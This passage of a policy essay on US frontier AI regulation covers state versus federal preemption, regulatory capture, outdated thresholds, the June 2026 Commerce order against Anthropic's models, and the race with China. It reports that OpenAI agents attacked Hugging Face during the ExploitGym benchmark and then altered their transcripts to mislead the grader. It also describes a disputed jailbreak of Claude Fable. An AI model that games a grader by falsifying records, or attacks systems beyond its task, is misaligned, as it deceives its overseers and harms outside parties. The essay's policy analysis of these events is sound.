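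The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 such laws in 2025, and very few of them regulate frontier developers, as SB 53 does. Section 9(b) would leave most of the others in force, so it could deliver only a small part of the saving even if Wagener's assumptions were right.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that state laws can contradict one another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. He adds that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave a state.

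This is a serious problem for AI law in general, but a smaller one for the frontier laws. A developer that meets New York's deadline for incident reports also meets California's longer one, and the revenue test limits the main duties to large companies. Schruers's worry that states will define the same terms differently is more relevant to these laws. If two states defined an incident differently, a developer would need lawyers to examine each case twice, possibly during an attack.

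### What the states can teach Congress

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose laws give Congress examples to build on. The June draft supports this view. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier rules drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia also thinks a three-year freeze is too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

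Comparing states will not show which frontier AI law prevents more attacks, however, because every state that regulates frontier AI regulates the same few companies. A model that is safer because of Illinois's audits is safer in Nevada too. If Utah and Nevada had different speed limits, by contrast, researchers could compare road deaths in the two states. States can still find out which definitions are workable and whether qualified auditors exist.

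Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Section 9 divides the work in much the same way. Most of HB 286 would belong to Congress under his own division, while the bill's child protection plan would belong to Utah. His complaint is mainly that Congress has not regulated the risks he would leave to it, and he plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

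Butler wants federal law to match the strongest protections in any state. Courts could then rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way only if a company cannot obey both laws or the state rule obstructs the federal one. If Congress required two audits a year because one state already did, every state would have the same rule without a federal ceiling on state requirements. That uniformity would end if a state required a third audit, so a trade group would still want a ceiling.

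Anthropic holds that federal law should displace state law only if a rigorous federal regime replaces it, and Amodei asks for a federal minimum in his November essay. The condition is sensible, but "rigorous" could describe either the text of a law or a working system. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators might not deliver a first assessment until 2029. If Congress displaced state audits in 2027 because it expected those evaluators, it would remove an existing protection before the replacement was working.

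### Whether the strictest state already sets the standard

A large state can set a national rule if companies find it easier to follow that rule everywhere than to treat the state separately. This is likely for frontier AI because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't test it carefully for Californians only. Anyone can read the framework that SB 53 makes the developer publish online. From 2028, an auditor under Illinois law will examine how the company as a whole follows its framework, and people in every state will benefit if the auditor finds a fault.

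If developers follow the strictest state law everywhere, a patchwork is less of a burden than the number of state laws suggests, since complying with that law takes most of the work needed to comply with the others. But legislators in Illinois can then decide how companies in California test their models, although most of the people affected cannot vote for them. That is the best argument for a national rule, but it is not a reason to make the rule weaker than the one in Illinois.

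State law is a less dependable national standard in other ways. An incident report to California informs California's officials, who cannot order a company to stop on behalf of other states. The strictest proposals have also not lasted so far. New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, Colorado replaced its law, and Utah's bill died. Developers have had to follow the strictest law that survived, which is much milder than the strictest proposal.

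### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the outline, the federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place, so someone would have to decide which state laws were more protective.

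The audit example is harder to decide when the audits differ in quality. Suppose the state requires two audits a year but lets the auditor rely on summaries that the company prepares, while Congress requires one audit with full access to company records. The state's rule is stronger on frequency but weaker on access. The second audit survives if a judge compares the laws one provision at a time, but the state may lose both of its required audits if the judge compares the laws as a whole.

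Disclosure raises a similar difficulty. The July bill keeps incident reports confidential. A state that made developers publish them would tell the public more, but an early report could reveal a weakness the developer had not yet fixed.

Congress could leave such decisions to the courts, but that would risk years of litigation and different rulings in different places. It could give them to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would decide quickly but would work for an administration that has spent a year trying to remove state laws. Or it could list the state laws that survive, which would be clear but would soon go out of date.

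Butler's approach avoids most of the problem by requiring a developer to obey both laws whenever it can. The developer would carry out the state's two audits and give the federal auditor full access, and nobody would need to rank the laws. A court would have to choose between them only when obeying one meant breaking the other.

### The votes in the new Congress

The Democrats who take control in January are more likely than the outgoing majority to favour a federal minimum. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

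She will have competition from other Democrats. Crowell & Moring lists a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would require a way to shut down AI systems, and a proposal by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is joining the House with his own plans for federal safety rules.

Trump could still veto a bill that sets a federal minimum. In his March framework, he asked Congress to displace burdensome state laws, and a federal minimum would leave the strictest of them in place. With 56 senators, the Democrats would also need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that the Senate usually requires to end debate.

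A strict ceiling might not have the votes either. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is limited evidence of this, because the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return. Some of those senators might accept a ceiling if Congress matched the strongest state law first. That might give Trump a national standard, but it would be far from the minimally burdensome one he wants.

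The full text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by early December. At a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected some progress but doubted it would be comprehensive. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, and Democrats will have full control of six more state governments, so the longer Congress takes, the more state laws a federal ceiling would have to override.

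## What a binding law could cost

Opponents of a binding law argue that it would protect today's largest developers from competition, go out of date quickly, let politicians punish companies they dislike, and help China catch up. Some of these costs depend on how Congress writes the law, but others would come with any rule strict enough to slow the race.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose two companies each charge $15 a month for a subscription that costs them $10 to provide. A new rule adds $1 to the first company's cost and $4 to the second's. The second company raises its price, which lets the first do the same, and both now charge $17. The first earns $6 per subscription instead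 of $5, while the second earns $3. Unless the higher price drives away too many customers, the first company makes more profit than before, without having to put its rival out of business.

Denicolò's leader profited from an environmental law in much this way. The American Conservative goes further and accuses Amodei of proposing a cartel. It compares his plan with one that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted the government to help trade associations keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine also recalls that American railways lobbied for published freight rates, which made it harder for them to undercut one another in secret.

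The railway comparison raises a real problem, because inspectors who check that no developer is secretly speeding up would also help a cartel catch cheats. The magazine adds that developers are losing money on the race, so a common slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. This is a fair objection to a speed limit, which could also preserve the leaders' ranking. It is weaker against audits, since an audit of Anthropic's security neither reduces its spending nor stops a competitor from building a better model.

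The magazine also expects heavy rules to stifle new companies. That depends partly on how much of the cost is fixed, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate for frontier developers, but suppose that writing a framework, filing reports and hiring an auditor cost every company $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate of $65 billion a year, 4% for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 40% for a startup with $50 million.

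The revenue test in the state laws exempts startups from the main duties, so a company with revenue just above $500 million bears the heaviest burden for its size. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers also apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion over three years. For a company at that threshold, a $20 million cost would be about 6% of a year's spending. Other costs grow with the company. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, and that kind of overhead gives a large developer no obvious advantage over a small one.

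*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives no figures for the startups' claim that the $500 million limit does not spare them, but they could be right for several reasons. A large customer may put the law's requirements into its contracts with every AI supplier, including exempt ones. A startup that builds its product on a frontier model may pay more for that model or wait longer for the next one. Investors may also put a lower value on a company that is about to cross the limit. Frazier wants legislators to look at what companies experience, and California could start by asking exempt firms what SB 53 has cost them.

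Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have a stronger complaint. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor or switch off every copy. A law that required this would effectively ban publishing the most capable models. The American Conservative suspects that these competitors are the real target of Amodei's proposals. It points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked this defensive work.

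Anthropic's head start in safety work would also give it an advantage over developers with weaker safeguards, such as xAI. But the public would benefit too if the money those developers had to spend paid for better containment of agents. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing when a duty adds cost without improving safety, for example by requiring a report that nobody reads or favouring an evaluator that one company already employs.

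### Rules that go out of date

As training methods improve, a computation threshold misses more of the dangerous models. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes four times California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in just over two years by one trained below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips may let ordinary companies exceed the threshold with models that are unremarkable by then. A revenue test would exempt many of those companies, but it would not extend the law to dangerous models trained below the threshold.

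Some gains in ability need no further training. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two settings that OpenAI added to its flagship model of June 2026. One gives the model more time to reason, and the other divides a task among several agents. Neither setting has to increase the number of operations used to train the model.

Legislators could use tests of dangerous abilities instead, but tests also become outdated. In trials on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and built parts of an attack but did not complete one unaided, so OpenAI graded it below "critical". But OpenAI warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

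A model may also cheat on a test. According to The American Conservative, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, then altered the transcripts of their work to mislead the automated grader. If a statute had made release depend on an ExploitGym score, officials would have based their decision on an unreliable result.

Congress can avoid writing such details into the statute by delegating them to an agency. The statute would describe the danger in general terms, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and the agency would choose the tests, publish them for comment and revise them as methods changed. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission amend its computation threshold and add models that fall below it. This flexibility gives officials more power, which they could abuse by, for example, lowering a threshold to cover a company that has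 annoyed the president. Congress could limit this risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and treat all models with the same abilities alike.

Frazier recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and a duty to collect evidence on whether the law works. He cites as a warning bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to software. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them. A sunset clause would make legislators reconsider such a law, but it would also let opponents end a useful law by blocking its renewal. A compulsory review every year or two would avoid this risk because the law would stay in force, though legislators could ignore the review.

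In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) thought the world should ideally pause AI development, but feared that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one. A rule with enough loopholes would work like an honour system. People who worried about the danger would obey its spirit or leave the field, while those who worried less would race ahead, so the law would make the average developer more reckless.

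Karnofsky also described how a temporary ban on large training runs could backfire. Suppose the ban lasts a year, during which developers double their stock of chips and halve the computation they need for a given result. When it ends, each can train a model with four times the effective computation of its last one. They would make that jump all at once, whereas without the ban they might have made it in several steps and learned something from each.

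Even so, he thought a legislated American moratorium on training runs larger than those at the time would probably do good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. He judged a pause by executive order worse if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His warning is mainly an argument for closing loopholes. He also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

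### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against its use for hacking. According to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters, officials had helped test the model and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

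News agencies that saw copies of the letter described Lutnick's reasons differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that Lutnick cited laws about such uses but gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be accurate if he named a danger without giving evidence that these models created it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also complains that the letter lacked specific details.

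Anthropic believed that the real reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

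Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon made the order look like possible retaliation. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to drop its limits on military use, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no clear reason for singling out Anthropic's. This does not prove that officials were retaliating, but they published no evidence that would let outsiders rule it out.

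They also used a law that Congress had not written for this purpose. Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter, without public consultation, that it needs a licence. But a person who sends a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export stretches the term. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might ask a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

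Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the order in court. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Congress had exempted these export powers from ordinary judicial review. The case, *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, concerned computer files for printing guns. A dissenting judge warned that the decision would let the new rules escape proper oversight. A company might still argue that an order violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. One of the model's users, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June in Washington, DC, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling is not binding.

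Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for its future models as well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore kept some influence over the company after the order ended.

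OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it began a preview of GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026), saying the government had asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes a staff memo in which Altman said officials would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Quartz also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

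Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the result a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI wants Congress to replace it with mandatory standards and a fair, clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. Rozenshtein and Anthropic also want Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic supports a power to block dangerous models but says the June order was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

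A statute would restrain officials if it required them to state the danger, show evidence to a judge and treat similar models alike. An order to withdraw Fable would have failed under such a law if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, because the flaws Fable found were minor and GPT-5.5 could find them too. The order might have succeeded on Sacks's account, but a judge would have seen the evidence.

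A statute could also extend official power. The export order rested on a doubtful reading of the law and formally applied only to foreigners, whereas the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would clearly cover Americans and a developer's own staff. The bill only partly closes the export route. Unless Congress closed it fully, an official who lacked the evidence to use one of these powers could try the other.

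Court review would also do little about requests like the one OpenAI received. A company that depends on a regulator's goodwill may agree to a private request without a formal order, and it has more reason to do so if that regulator can shut down its main product. Congress could reduce this pressure by requiring officials to put every request to delay a release in writing and report it to a congressional committee.

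The June episode supports the fear that politicians will misuse power over AI companies, but it also shows that they can do so without a frontier AI law. Such a law is therefore more likely to restrain them than embolden them, as long as it is the only way officials can stop a model on safety grounds.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

American law cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the gap between them will shrink. People disagree about how large it is. Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. The American Conservative sees Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek as serious competitors to the American companies. Both could be right, since a cheaper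 model can win customers even if it is well behind the best one.

The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. American developers may keep more capable models for internal use, so a comparison of public models could understate their lead. A model may be less useful for other work than its benchmark score suggests. The table shows how a complete halt to progress in the United States would affect three possible leads if foreign developers continued at their usual speed.

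| American lead at the start | After a 3-month halt | After a 6-month halt | After a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 8 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead | Level |

Pacing would shorten the American lead less than a halt would. Six months at half speed would shorten it by three months. But a permanent rule would keep shrinking it. If American progress ran a quarter slower than before and foreign progress didn't change, the United States would lose three months of its lead every year, and an eight-month lead would be gone in under three years.

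These figures are too pessimistic if foreign developers depend on American ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying Claude. If half of a follower's progress came from copying American models, a six-month halt in the United States would shorten the lead by about three months. The figures are too optimistic if somebody steals an American model's weights, because the thief would catch up at once. Time spent on better security could therefore protect part of the lead that American developers would lose in a slowdown.

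The United States can also slow its competitors by restricting their supply of advanced chips, which they need to train large models and run them for many users. Trump weakened these restrictions in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% tariff. In November 2026 senior Democrats opened an investigation into the sales. They allege in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department approved buyers with ties to China's government and military, including companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. These are accusations by political rivals, but if they are even partly true, the government is giving up some of the lead that opponents of regulation want to protect.

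Congress could also require foreign developers to meet American safety rules before they sell to American customers, as the EU does for its own market. That would protect American companies from less careful competitors at home, and might persuade some foreign developers to adopt the same safeguards everywhere. It would not affect what a Chinese laboratory builds for China, and it would be hard to apply to models that people can download for free. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar point about exports, noting that officials can track chips by serial number but have no physical checkpoint where they can stop software.

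An agreement with China would deal with the problem more directly, but neither side received Amodei's September proposal well. Alberto quotes Trump as replying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments would need a way to check each other's progress, and each would have to believe that an uncontrolled race endangered its own country. An American slowdown might help persuade China that the United States was sincere, but it might also lead China to speed up and take the lead.

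The remaining reply is that a lead is valuable partly because a country can use some of that time to make its systems safer. Suppose that without a slowdown the United States has a 90% chance of building a very powerful AI system first, and a 70% chance of keeping it under control if it does. Suppose also that a slowdown cuts the chance of being first to 75%, and that nobody else could build such a system safely. Without the slowdown, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. To match that with the slowdown, the United States would have to raise its chance of keeping control to 84%, since 0.75 × 0.84 is also 63%.

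If a foreign developer would have a 50% chance of keeping control, the break-even point falls to 74%. The case for slowing down then depends less on the exact size of the lead than on how much researchers can improve safety in the extra time. A six-month delay may be worthwhile if companies use it to secure their models and learn to contain their agents, but not if they spend it waiting for officials to write a form.

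### The costs that voluntary restraint also bears

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals and to foreign developers, including those in China. The national lead shrinks less than it would under a binding law, because the American rivals can carry on. If all the American developers agreed to slow down together, the effect on the national lead would be the same as under a law with the same limits.

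Karnofsky's warning about honour systems also applies more to voluntary restraint than to any of the state laws, since the least worried developer can refuse to take part. Voluntary restraint avoids rigidity because a company can change its policy as soon as a test goes out of date, but the company can also weaken the policy when keeping it becomes expensive.

A voluntary approach does not keep politics out. Fable went through cooperative government testing before its release, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request while a voluntary review scheme was in place. Neither arrangement gave the companies clear grounds for a refusal or a judge to appeal to.

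Voluntary restraint compares best with binding law on the advantage it gives incumbents. A developer that pays for its own safeguards raises its own costs without raising its rivals'. That changes if the leading companies agree on a common pace, because they could then limit competition among themselves without the public duties and government supervision that a statute could impose.
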